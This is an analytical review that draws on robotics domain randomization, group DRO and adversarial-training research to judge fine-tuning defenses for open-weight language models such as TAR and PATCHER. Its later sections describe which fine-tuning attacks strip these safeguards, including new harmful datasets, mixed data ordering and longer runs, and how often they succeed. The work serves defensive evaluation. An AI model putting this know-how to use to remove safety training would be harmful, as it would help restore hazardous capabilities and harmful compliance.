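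Widening the ranges by 10% reduced the share of successful simulated walks only from 94.1% to 89.5%. The average may understate the effect, since many of the new draws still had most of their settings inside the old ranges. The controller failed completely on kinds of change that training had never included. With springs added to the joints, it stopped making progress or fell. On soft, uneven ground and with altered feet, it fell within six seconds in all three runs. It also fell on a real gym mat 6 cm thick, although it had walked on the laboratory floor. The wider ranges would correspond to an attacker using slightly different settings, and the springs to an attacker using something more like a new method.

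Cha and colleagues then tried a more general kind of variation. Whatever a designer randomizes affects the robot's movement as extra forces at its joints would, but ordinary randomization can only produce the patterns of force that the simulator's equations allow. They therefore replaced most of it with a small neural network that turns the robot's current state into extra forces, and drew new random weights for the network at the start of each episode. While training with these forces, the controller never encountered springs or soft ground.

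| Test | Ordinary randomization | Random neural-network forces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training ranges | 94.1% success | 99.7% success |
| Ranges 10% wider | 89.5% success | 98.4% success |
| Springs in the joints (target speed 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Soft, uneven ground and altered feet | Fell in all runs | Did not fall |
| Real gym mat | Fell in all runs | Did not fall |

This is some of the best evidence that random variation can protect against specific changes that nobody simulated. The type of variation mattered. A simpler method that adds random forces regardless of the robot's state succeeded in only 82.3% of walks, even within the ordinary ranges. But the comparison comes from the new method's developers, and their baseline may have been weak. In the spring experiment, the baseline walked at only 0.42 m/s before they added any springs.

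He and Xu's survey describes a 2025 experiment with a similar result. Researchers trained walking controllers on about a thousand computer-generated robot bodies and found that the controllers generalized better as the number of bodies grew. The controllers also worked on two real robots whose bodies had not been in the training set, though both shared a convention for controlling their motors. Training on a few narrow sources can instead make generalization worse. In another study in the survey, policies trained on a few dissimilar datasets learned features that only distinguished the datasets, and generalized poorly.

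Randomization has helped less where simulators get the underlying physics wrong. He and Xu report that a robot trained to handle cloth in a randomized simulator succeeded in the real world roughly 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging. Across several studies of soft objects, they find that randomizing more heavily narrowed the gap between simulation and reality least. Changing what the robot transferred from simulation, for example a single useful movement rather than a complete controller, narrowed it more.

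### Overfitting to a finite set of simulators

Even when the real world follows the same distribution as the simulators, a designer can only train on a limited number of them. Write J(θ, ξ) for the score of controller θ in simulator ξ, and J(θ) for its average over all possible simulators. The designer draws n simulators and picks the controller with the highest average score on them, Ĵₙ(θ). Muratore and colleagues show that

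E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = max J(θ),

where E is the average over possible draws and each maximum is over controllers. The left side is the score that the designer expects to see after training, and the right side is the best average score that any controller can really achieve. The difference is called the simulation optimization bias. It arises because the winning controller is partly the one that happens to suit the simulators drawn, and it shrinks as n grows.

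They illustrate the bias with a person about to be launched from a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet it is and has to set the spring to keep the expected height of the flight as low as possible. In 30 random draws, one planet will usually come up a little too often, so the best setting for those draws will suit that planet a little too well. With the values in their example, the flight is about 0.91 m higher in reality than the estimate from the simulations.

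Their training method, SPOTA, checks for this kind of overfitting:

1. Train a candidate controller on a random set of simulators.
2. Starting from the candidate, train several reference controllers, each on a fresh random set.
3. Compare the candidate with each reference controller in the simulators on which that reference controller trained.
4. If the reference controllers might be better by more than a chosen margin, start again with more simulators.

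The result is an approximate limit on how much performance the candidate loses in another simulator from the same distribution. It does not apply to a real machine that the distribution leaves out.

Defenses trained on simulated attacks should have the same bias. It is probably larger for PATCHER, which trains on 15 attacks, than for TAR, which trains on 750, although TAR's attacks come from only six attackers. A defender could apply SPOTA's check by hardening more copies of the model against new attacks, but this would multiply the compute needed for training.

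### The bounds of Chen and colleagues

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, ask when domain randomization can succeed without any real data. They consider a set of M simulators that share the same states and actions but differ in what each action does. They assume that one of these simulators matches the real world exactly, though the designer does not know which. An attempt lasts H steps and earns at most one point per step. The quantity of interest is

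Gap(π) = V* − V(π),

where V* is the highest total reward that any controller can expect in the real world, and V(π) is what controller π can expect there. The worst possible gap is H.

For the first step of the proof, suppose some controller loses at most C points in every simulator, compared with the best controller for that simulator. Domain randomization picks the controller with the highest average reward over all M simulators, so its average loss is also at most C. The simulator that matches reality has 1/M of the training weight, so by the coverage bound the loss there is at most M × C.

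We still need to show that some controller has a small C, and memory makes this possible. Suppose there are two simulators, and one has a motor's wires swapped, so that "left" moves the robot right. A controller that reacts only to the current state can't tell which simulator it is in, so at every step its action will be wrong in one of them. A controller with memory can try "left" once, see which way the robot moves, and act correctly from then on, so it loses only a point or two however long the attempt lasts.

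In general, simulators can be so similar that a controller never works out which one it is in. Chen and colleagues still prove that

Gap(π) ≤ constant × D√(M³H log(MH))

for the controller that domain randomization produces. D limits how many steps a robot needs, on average, to get from any state to any other if it acts well. If an attempt becomes 100 times as long, the bound grows a little more than tenfold, so the loss per step falls by almost 90%. Doubling the number of simulators raises the bound by a factor of at least 2.8. If the simulators all differ clearly from one another, the gap grows much more slowly still, in proportion to a power of log H. Chen and colleagues also prove that no controller can do better than order √(DMH) on every set of simulators.

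The limit D excludes mistakes the robot cannot recover from. Without this limit, the gap can grow in proportion to H, so domain randomization can fail throughout the attempt.

When settings come from continuous ranges, there are infinitely many simulators, so Chen and colleagues replace 1/M with the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. They also assume that nearby simulators give similar rewards. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that under uniform randomization this probability is exponentially small when there are many settings. A designer therefore needs to know a lot about the real system in advance or use a worst-case objective.

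Memory has also been important in practice. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that infers the properties of its surroundings from its recent movements and adapts in a fraction of a second. A humanoid called Digit walked outdoors, controlled by a network that reads the robot's past observations and actions and whose weights stayed fixed. The type of controller that Rizvi and Tomar used for their pendulum has no memory in its standard form, which may be one reason the wide range helped so little.

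### Fitting the randomization to real data

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a designer who has recordings of the real system. Each recording consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The designer chooses a normal distribution over the simulator's settings ξ, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to maximize

Σᵢ log E[P_ξ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)],

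where the sum runs over the recordings, E is the average over settings drawn from the distribution, and P_ξ is the probability of the next state in a simulator with settings ξ. In other words, the designer looks for the distribution of simulators that makes the recorded events most likely.

Fickinger and colleagues assume that one setting ξ* reproduces the real system exactly and that the recordings are informative enough to rule out every other setting. Under some further technical conditions, they prove that μ approaches ξ* and Σ approaches zero as the number of recordings grows, so with unlimited data the randomization disappears and a single accurate simulator remains. This agrees with Rizvi and Tomar's finding that zero width worked best once they had measurements. The theorem does not give the number of recordings needed. If the recordings fit several settings equally well, the estimate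 approaches the set of those settings but may not approach the true one.

They also consider what happens when no simulator is exactly right. Let Δ be the largest difference, in total variation distance, between the real and the fitted probabilities of the next state. Then

real gap ≤ gap in the fitted simulator + 4H²Δ.

If Δ is 0.001, the last term is 40 points in an attempt of 100 steps, where the maximum is 100. In an attempt of 1,000 steps, the term is 4,000 points, four times the maximum of 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. Small errors in every step can add up to a large difference over a long attempt.

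### Released models compared with robots

None of these robotics papers discusses the safeguards of released language models, so the comparison here is an inference. A defender has one advantage over a robot designer, because a simulated fine-tuning run is a real attack on a copy of the model. An actual attacker who uses the same weights, data and settings will get much the same result, whereas a robot simulator may model materials such as cloth badly. The defender's reality gap comes almost entirely from not knowing which attack someone will use.

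A robot controller that fails in 5.9% of simulated conditions may be adequate, because nothing steers the robot toward those conditions. An attacker, however, will look for the fine-tuning settings that defeat a defense. The robotics results are therefore more relevant to accidental damage than to deliberate attacks. EPOpt and the adversary that pushes the robot off balance resemble an attacker more closely, but even they search for hard conditions only during training.

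A model also has no good counterpart to a robot's memory. During fine-tuning, the attacker's optimizer determines how the weights change, and the model can't take actions to identify the attack. The changing weights do contain a trace of the attack so far, which a defense can use. TAR's loss of general ability under attack is a crude example. But the bounds of Chen and colleagues depend on a controller that uses its experience to do better in later steps, whereas extra fine-tuning steps usually help the attacker. The bounds also assume that the robot can recover from any mistake, but an attacker can save the weights as soon as the safeguards fail, which leaves the model no chance to recover.

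A developer can partly reproduce real trials by inviting outsiders to attack the model before release and adding the successful attacks to the training set, much as SimOpt corrects a simulator. But a robot's recordings come from the machine that the controller will run on, and the guarantee of Fickinger and colleagues requires one true setting ξ* for the estimate to approach. Attackers have no single true setting, and they can change their methods in response to the defense. After release, the developer can use what it learns only to improve the next model.

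Fine-tuning also differs from robot simulation in that small changes can have large effects. Qi and colleagues broke the RepNoise defense by reshuffling the attacker's examples. In contrast, Fickinger and colleagues argue that a slight change in a robot's mass or friction usually changes its movement only slightly, even when its feet hit the ground abruptly.

All fine-tuning attacks act through changes to the weights, just as all errors in a robot simulator act through forces on the robot. The random forces that worked for the humanoid therefore suggest that a defender could disturb the weights directly instead of listing attacks. VAA already does something similar. However, the humanoid's controller moves only 12 joints, while a typical model in these experiments has about 8 billion weights. In a space that large, a random disturbance typically has only about 0.001% of its length in the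 direction of any particular attack, so defenses of this type have to search for harmful disturbances, which again requires some assumption about what attackers will do.

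## Evidence from classifiers trained for the worst case

Most of the robots in these experiments trained for average performance, so it is unclear whether a worst-case objective would protect better. Image and text classifiers are good for testing this because they take little compute to train, and researchers can leave an entire kind of input out of training and measure how often the model fails on it.

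### Known groups

Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO on three tasks in which a clue usually points to the right answer but is sometimes misleading. In Waterbirds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the researchers placed the birds on new backgrounds. The background is usually a good guide because most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. MultiNLI is a text task about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the rarest group consists of sentences that contain such a word but still follow.

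Each combination of clue and correct answer forms a group. The table shows the percentage of new examples that the networks classified correctly in their worst group. "Ordinary training" minimizes the average loss over all training examples.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
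| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but did almost nothing on the other two tasks. The networks were large enough to classify at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing to correct. The failures only appear on new examples, which the training objective doesn't include.

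Regularization, which means holding a model back from fitting its training data perfectly, changed this. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or penalized large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual. The networks then had to make some errors in training. Under the strong weight penalty, ordinary training concentrated those errors in the rare groups, and its training accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Group DRO's average accuracy on new examples was at most about three percentage points lower than that of ordinary training under the same regularization.

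Small groups remained harder to learn from. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points between training and new examples for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of examples and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

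*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports another problem with small groups. The study, which used lung scans and had only five training examples in one group, found that group DRO can put all its weight on a single hard group. A penalty that pulls the weights toward equality prevented this.

When a defender sorts simulated attacks into known types, group DRO should therefore help only if the model can't memorize the attacks. TAR simulates roughly 125 attacks per attacker, which is closer to the 56 waterbirds on land than to the 1,387 blond men. The model could also memorize VAA's groups of safety examples.

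### New mixtures of known groups

A model that performs well on new examples from every group also performs well on any new mixture of the groups, because its expected loss on a mixture can't exceed its expected loss on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested keeping the average-case objective but giving rare groups more weight, so that every group counted equally, with regularization tuned for each method. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a little below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, equal weighting reached 64.8%, worse than ordinary training (66.4%) and far worse than group DRO (77.7%). They also constructed an example in which no choice of weights leads to the best worst-case solution. It has the same structure as the earlier choice among defenses A, B and C when C has a loss of 0.6.

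Without strong regularization, the weights may not affect the final solution. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study every method that repeatedly assigns weights qᵢ to the training examples and lowers the weighted loss Σqᵢℓᵢ, including group DRO and most other forms of DRO. They prove that, under certain conditions, all these methods reach the same solution as ordinary training.

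A small example shows why. Suppose a linear model has three weights, all starting at zero, and trains on two examples with squared loss. The input (1, 0, 1) should give 1, and the input (0, 1, 1) should give 0. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each input to the weights, so the weights always have the form

a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b).

Fitting both examples exactly requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, and the only solution is a = 2/3, b = −1/3. Giving the second example ten times as much weight changes how we reach this solution, but not the solution itself.

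Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, equal weighting of the two digits and group DRO all produced the same weights. A weak penalty on moving away from the starting weights made no difference. A penalty 100 times as strong separated the three solutions, but the training loss then no longer reached zero. They also proved that if a very wide neural network trained with squared loss ends with a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of an ordinarily trained model by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Regularization therefore has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before reweighting can have much effect, which agrees with the results on CelebA.

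The theorems cover linear models and extremely wide networks that train for a very long time, so they're only a rough guide to real networks. On Waterbirds, group DRO gained 17 points under the usual settings even though the network fitted every training image. The theorems also assume a fixed set of training examples. TAR's examples change with the model's weights, while PATCHER fits the assumption better because it reuses its attack vectors.

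In the setting that Zhai and colleagues analyze, the final model depends on its starting point and on which examples it trained on, but not on how heavily each example was weighted. Adding a new type of attack can therefore change the final model, even though giving more weight to an existing type can't.

### Wholly new domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test of how well image classifiers handle a domain that was absent from training. One of its seven datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network might train on the first three and be tested on sketches. Each domain is left out in turn. The paper compared nine training methods, which required training 45,900 networks.

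Ordinary training on the pooled domains averaged 67.0% accuracy on the domains left out. The best method, which makes the network's internal features statistically similar across domains, reached 67.2%. Group DRO reached 65.5%, and most of its deficit came from a single dataset. MLDG, the method closest to simulating attacks, reached 66.8%. It uses some of the training domains as stand-ins for new ones, much as an inner loop uses a simulated attacker as a stand-in for a real one.

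This shows that methods designed to exploit the differences between domains added almost nothing. It doesn't show that variety is useless, since ordinary training also had several domains to learn from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong performance of ordinary training to larger networks, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and shifts in color.

They also found that results depend on how researchers choose a method's settings, because a new domain provides no data for tuning. When they chose settings by accuracy on the left-out domain itself, the accuracy of ordinary training rose to 68.9%. On one artificial dataset, where color is a misleading clue, this raised the accuracy of a method called IRM from 51.8% to 70.2%. A defense can gain a similar advantage if its developers tune it on attackers they later report as unseen.

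Newer methods have improved only modestly on these results. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ordinary training and 85.2% to 86.4% for three newer methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with ordinary training in 2020, so part of the gain may reflect a weaker baseline. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gained about two to four points on three datasets when most of the network stayed fixed. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the held-out domain, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. That test left little room for improvement because the network had already trained on many similar photographs. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that giving a classifier information about the domain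 usually helped on PACS but made little difference with the largest pretrained models.

### New kinds of attack on images

In research on adversarial examples, an opponent chooses the new domains, unlike in DomainBed. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training runs such an attack on each training image and trains the classifier on the altered version. Attackers can change images in several ways. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel a little, an ℓ₁ attack can change a few pixels a lot, and a spatial attack moves or rotates all or part of the image.

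*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that protection against one type of perturbation can rule out protection against another. In its example, an input has one feature that usually reveals the right answer and many others that each provide a faint hint. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands small changes to every feature, but an attacker can defeat it by changing the strong feature a lot. A classifier that adds up the faint hints withstands that attack but is vulnerable to small changes to every feature. No classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than random guessing.

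The conflict was milder on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under such attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ for each image. Training on the more harmful of the two attacks for each image raised the second figure to 61.1%. Training on both equally gave 59.4%, so the worst-case objective made little difference. This may be because both networks fitted all their training data, which was also the reason in the group DRO experiments. Networks trained against a single attack type reached at least 66.2% against that type, so protecting against both still reduced accuracy.

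Attackers can also combine two known types in a single image. A network trained on both ℓ∞ and spatial attacks classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. Blends fall outside any mixture of the known groups because no training image contained both changes at once. A fine-tuning attacker could similarly combine a dataset and an optimizer that each appeared in the simulations, but never together.

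On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training partly taught the network to defeat the simulated attacker's method, which was to follow gradients. The network learned features that left ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks with no useful gradient (an ℓ₂ attack limits the overall length of the change to the image). Attacks that didn't need gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. This is a form of overfitting to the simulator, and more gradient-based tests would not have revealed it.

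The results are mixed when an attack type is absent from training altogether. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found that existing defenses gave little protection against such attacks. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, then treated each attack as a domain and trained on three attacks as well as unaltered images. They compared a plain average of the losses with

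average loss + β · variance of the losses across attacks,

which encourages similar protection against every training attack.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with a single ℓ₂ attack and added a penalty on how far the attack can move the network's outputs from their values on the unaltered image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 under two types of attack that neither group used in this training. The groups used different networks, so their rows are not directly comparable.

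| Training | Spatial attack | Recoloring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues: ℓ∞ attack only | 12.1% | 50.5% |
| Three attacks, plain average | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| Three attacks, with variance penalty | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| Dai and colleagues: ℓ₂ attack only | 2.1% | 44.9% |
| ℓ₂ attack, with output penalty | 48.2% | 65.5% |

Protection transferred to new attack types here, sometimes by a large margin, but training on a greater variety of attacks wasn't enough to produce this. Averaging over three attacks gave less protection than training on one. Adding the variance penalty reversed that result for the two attacks in the table. Against a set of stronger attacks of familiar types, however, training with the penalty reached 27.9%, slightly below the 28.9% from training on ℓ∞ alone.

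Training on an additional attack can also make a model more vulnerable to an unseen one. When Dai and colleagues continued training the ordinary ℓ₂ model on spatial attacks as well, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which were unseen, fell from 28.4% to 12.5%. Its accuracy under recoloring attacks, also unseen, rose from 44.9% to 49.0%.

Average protection improved more than worst-case protection. In a test with 12 attack types, 11 of them absent from training, a weaker version of the output penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%. When the attacker could choose the most harmful type for each image, accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%. Penalizing changes in output under random noise gave similar results, with 49.2% average and 6.2% worst-case accuracy, but accuracy under the familiar ℓ₂ attack fell by more than three points. Random variation can help against unseen attacks without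 simulating any of them, but an attacker who can choose the attack type would still succeed on most images.

Dai and colleagues also compared ways of training on four known attacks. Drawing one attack at random for each batch gave 30.8% accuracy against the worst of the four. Averaging over all four every time, the average-case objective, gave 30.4% and took about four times as long. Training on the most harmful attack for each image, the worst-case objective, gave 37.4% but took more than four times as long as random draws.

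### When the perturbation is a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning changes the weights that contain the defense, while an altered image leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. If a classifier withstands attacks on 60% of images, the attacker has to attack each new image separately and will fail on most of them. With fine-tuning, the attacker needs only one successful run to produce a model that may comply with most harmful requests.

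The defender's gradient is also less reliable in TAR and PATCHER than in adversarial training. In adversarial training, the attacker chooses a change δ to the image that maximizes the loss ℓ(θ, δ), and the defender adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to minimize the same loss. If the attacker has found the true maximum, a slight adjustment of δ would make no difference to the loss, so the defender can treat δ as a constant and still get the right gradient. This result, known as Danskin's theorem, doesn't justify the same shortcut in TAR and PATCHER, because their attackers minimize a different loss and stop after a fixed number of steps.

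The number of simulated attacks also differs. The initial training by Dai and colleagues made 100 passes through CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, which involves about five million attacks, compared with 750 in TAR and 15 in PATCHER. Even with millions of attacks, image classifiers learned to resist the types used in training much better than new ones. Fine-tuning defenses have far fewer examples to generalize from.

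Researchers usually limit changes to an image so that a person would still recognize what it shows. Fine-tuning has no comparable limit, apart from the attacker's budget and the need to keep the model useful. Dai and colleagues' output penalty would also be hard to adapt to fine-tuning. An image classifier should give the same answer after a small change to the image, but an honest user fine-tunes a model to change its answers. A penalty on all changes to its answers would block harmless fine-tuning too, as SpecDef does.

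Some defenses for images don't work for open models. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that cleaning an image before classifying it protects against new types of attack better than adversarial training does, but an attacker running an open model can skip the cleaning step. Dai and colleagues designed their method for defenders who retrain a classifier whenever a new attack appears, but retraining doesn't help once the weights are public.

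## Tests on unseen attackers by the defenses' own developers

Most defenses against fine-tuning resist the kinds of attack used in training better than they resist new ones, as image classifiers do. Developers have tested their defenses against attackers that differ from the simulated ones in data, run length, learning rate, optimizer, form of update or training objective. Some of these changes make little difference, while others remove most of the protection.

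### TAR's overall results

Tamirisa and colleagues ran each of their 26 biosecurity attackers three times, with different random seeds. After these attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 35.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for random guessing. They also adapted two earlier methods, MLAC and SOPHON, to language models. SOPHON was a method for small image models.

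| Model | General knowledge before attack | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| SOPHON, adapted | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR closed 78% of the gap between the undefended model and random guessing, but it also reduced general accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing would score 25% on these questions too, so the model lost about 30% of its accuracy above chance. SOPHON's low score after attacks means little, because the adapted model could hardly answer anything. MLAC did worse than TAR in every column, although MLAC's own developers might have adapted it better.

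In the other two subjects, TAR's scores after attacks were closer to chance, at 27.1% for chemical security and 28.6% for cybersecurity. The undefended model scored only 47.8% and 46.4% there, so there was less accuracy to remove. General accuracy fell by 11.7 and 7.5 points.

TAR still allowed some harmless fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

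An average over 26 attackers can be low even if a few succeed, and an adversary needs only one successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues report that accuracy stayed near chance for nearly all attackers, so the remaining few must have done much better than the average. If six attackers had completely restored the model's knowledge and the other 20 had achieved nothing, the average would have been about the same.

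The average also depends on which attackers the developers chose. All 26 ran for 500 steps instead of 64, and most differed in at least one other way.

| What else changed | Number of attackers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Only harmless text | 2 |
| Hazardous text from a new source | 2 |
| Harmless and hazardous text in separate phases, as in one of the simulated setups | 2 |
| Optimizer | 6 |
| Learning rate or the way it varies during the run | 6 |
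| Number of examples per step | 4 |
| LoRA adapter instead of all the weights | 2 |

Two attackers used hazardous text from a new source, while 20 used only the passages from the Pile that the simulated attackers had used. The average therefore mainly reflects robustness to new optimizer settings rather than to new data. Some attackers were also not entirely unseen, because Tamirisa and colleagues added several to the test after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR. These attackers influenced the final design and may have made the average look better.

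### New data

TAR's developers report that the model also resisted fine-tuning on the new hazardous biology texts. They could not run the same test for chemical security or cybersecurity because they had no new dataset of comparable quality.

For refusals, all the test attackers trained on Toxic-DPO, a collection of harmful answers that the simulated attackers had not used. TAR did much worse here than with hazardous knowledge. After the attacks, the TAR model fulfilled an average of 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even before any attack, TAR had raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered its conversation score on MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The new data may not be the only reason for the weak result, since refusal training also used a different loss and only 100 updates.

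*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* shows the effect of data more clearly, because only the source of the harmful examples changes. In the standard test, an attacker fine-tunes a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, the dataset used in the simulated attacks, or from one of two other datasets. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of test requests.

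| Source of harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (new examples) | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6% | 34.6% | 38% |
| Toxic-DPO | 57.5% | 48.1% | 16% |

PATCHER generalizes well to new examples from the same source, but it loses almost three quarters of its benefit when the attack uses Toxic-DPO. The result also varies with the test requests. On AdvBench, the Toxic-DPO attack succeeded almost as often against PATCHER (71.4%) as against ordinary safety training (76.1%).

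The harmless examples in the attacker's data also affect how often the attack succeeds. When PATCHER's developers replaced the mathematics problems with general instructions and kept BeaverTails as the harmful source, the attack success rate against PATCHER rose from 20.9% to 42.8%. Against ordinary safety training, it fell slightly, to 48.8%. With programming tasks, the rates were 36.2% for PATCHER and 48.7% for ordinary training. The developers suggest that general instructions interfere more with the safeguard because they resemble the harmful data more closely than mathematics does. PATCHER's simulated attackers train only on harmful data, so its training doesn't include this kind of interference.

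The defense also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. PATCHER's developers think a larger dataset makes the attack path less predictable, so it more often leaves the region the simulated attacks covered.

Attackers are easier to resist when their data come from the same source as the simulated data. PATCHER's simulated attacks damaged the model's safe answers less with each round, so protection against earlier attacks carried over to later ones. This is good evidence that the defense generalizes, but only to new samples from the same source.

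### Generalization or patching in TAR

TAR's most direct test of coverage compares training against all six simulated biosecurity attackers with training against four. The smaller set leaves out the two mixed-data attackers, which Tamirisa and colleagues added after a similar attack broke an earlier version.

| Training attackers | Average over all 26 test attackers | Average over the two mixed-data attackers |
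|---|---|---|
| Without mixed data | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With mixed data | 35.2% | 29.7% |

Tamirisa and colleagues call this "targeted patching" and see it as a way to fix weaknesses as testers find them. The 29-point improvement on the mixed-data attackers does look like patching, because the developers added a simulated version of the kind of attack that had succeeded. But that version had only 64 steps, so the protection carried over to attacks almost eight times as long.

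It is more informative to calculate the average over the other 24 attackers, which fell from 43.8% to 35.7%. These attackers account for 77% of the total improvement, so adding one kind of attack also helped against others. Two of the 24 used only harmless text, as the new simulated attackers did in their first phase. But even if those two had gone from complete success to complete failure, the average for the remaining 22 would still have fallen by almost five points.

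This looks like real generalization, but part of the improvement could come from more training against attacks that use familiar data. The new simulated attackers took their hazardous text from the Pile, and 20 of the 26 test attackers used only that text. If TAR draws its attackers equally often, adding the new ones raised the share of simulated attacks that use the Pile from a half to two thirds. A version with two extra Pile attackers and no harmless phase would separate the two explanations, but Tamirisa and colleagues do not report one. They also do not say whether a repeated training run would give the same difference.

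It is also unclear how closely the simulated attack matched the test attack. In the descriptions of TAR's training and of this experiment, the harmless text comes first and the hazardous text second. But in the description of the test attackers, hazardous text comes first, for 40% of the run, and harmless text fills the rest. The paper reports that this combination broke earlier versions. The attackers' numbers don't resolve the discrepancy, because the paper numbers the two mixed-data attackers differently in different places.

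If the order was the same in training and testing, the improvement on these attackers was mostly a fix for an attack that TAR had already simulated. If it was reversed, TAR learned to resist a kind of attack that it had never simulated, and the experiment is stronger evidence of generalization than TAR's developers suggest. The reversed order would plausibly be especially dangerous for TAR, because TAR relies partly on the model losing its general ability under attack, and a second phase of harmless training could restore some of it.

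The order of the data did matter in PATCHER's tests. Against a model trained with PATCHER, an attack succeeded 30.8% of the time when it ended with harmful data and 21.9% when it ended with harmless data. Against ordinary safety training, the rates were 44.5% and 30.2%. PATCHER simulated neither order in training, and it lowered the success rate by roughly 30% relative to ordinary safety training in both cases, about half the reduction it achieved in the standard test.

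### Longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps with new biology texts. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then dropped. Each increase in the length of the simulated attacks made this plateau higher and longer.

In one such attack on the 64-step version, the loss levelled off after about 200 steps and never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A model protected by LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, lost its protection in fewer than 20 steps. However, the attack on TAR used a single ordering of the data. After fixing a fault in how their software shuffled the examples, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the attack with five orderings. All five runs stayed on the plateau for 500 steps, but the runs then began to diverge. Their main tests stop at 500 steps, so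 the averages don't include the less reliable later steps.

Against the 2,000-step test attack of PATCHER's developers, 50 simulated steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, with smaller gains beyond that.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) gives a possible reason for the improvement. It applies similar training to an image model whose safeguard keeps it from reproducing protected pictures. Longer simulated attacks matched the direction of a real attack's later updates better than short ones. A short simulation may mostly show the defender how an attack begins. Once the simulation is long enough to reveal the general direction, more steps would add less.

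Step counts can exaggerate the difference between simulated and test attacks. PATCHER's test attack is almost seven times as long as its simulated attack, but only a fifth of its examples are harmful. At four examples per step, the simulated attacker trains on 1,200 harmful examples and the test attacker on about 1,600. TAR's simulated attacker trains on about 4,100 examples and its test attacker on 32,000, which is a much harder test of run length.

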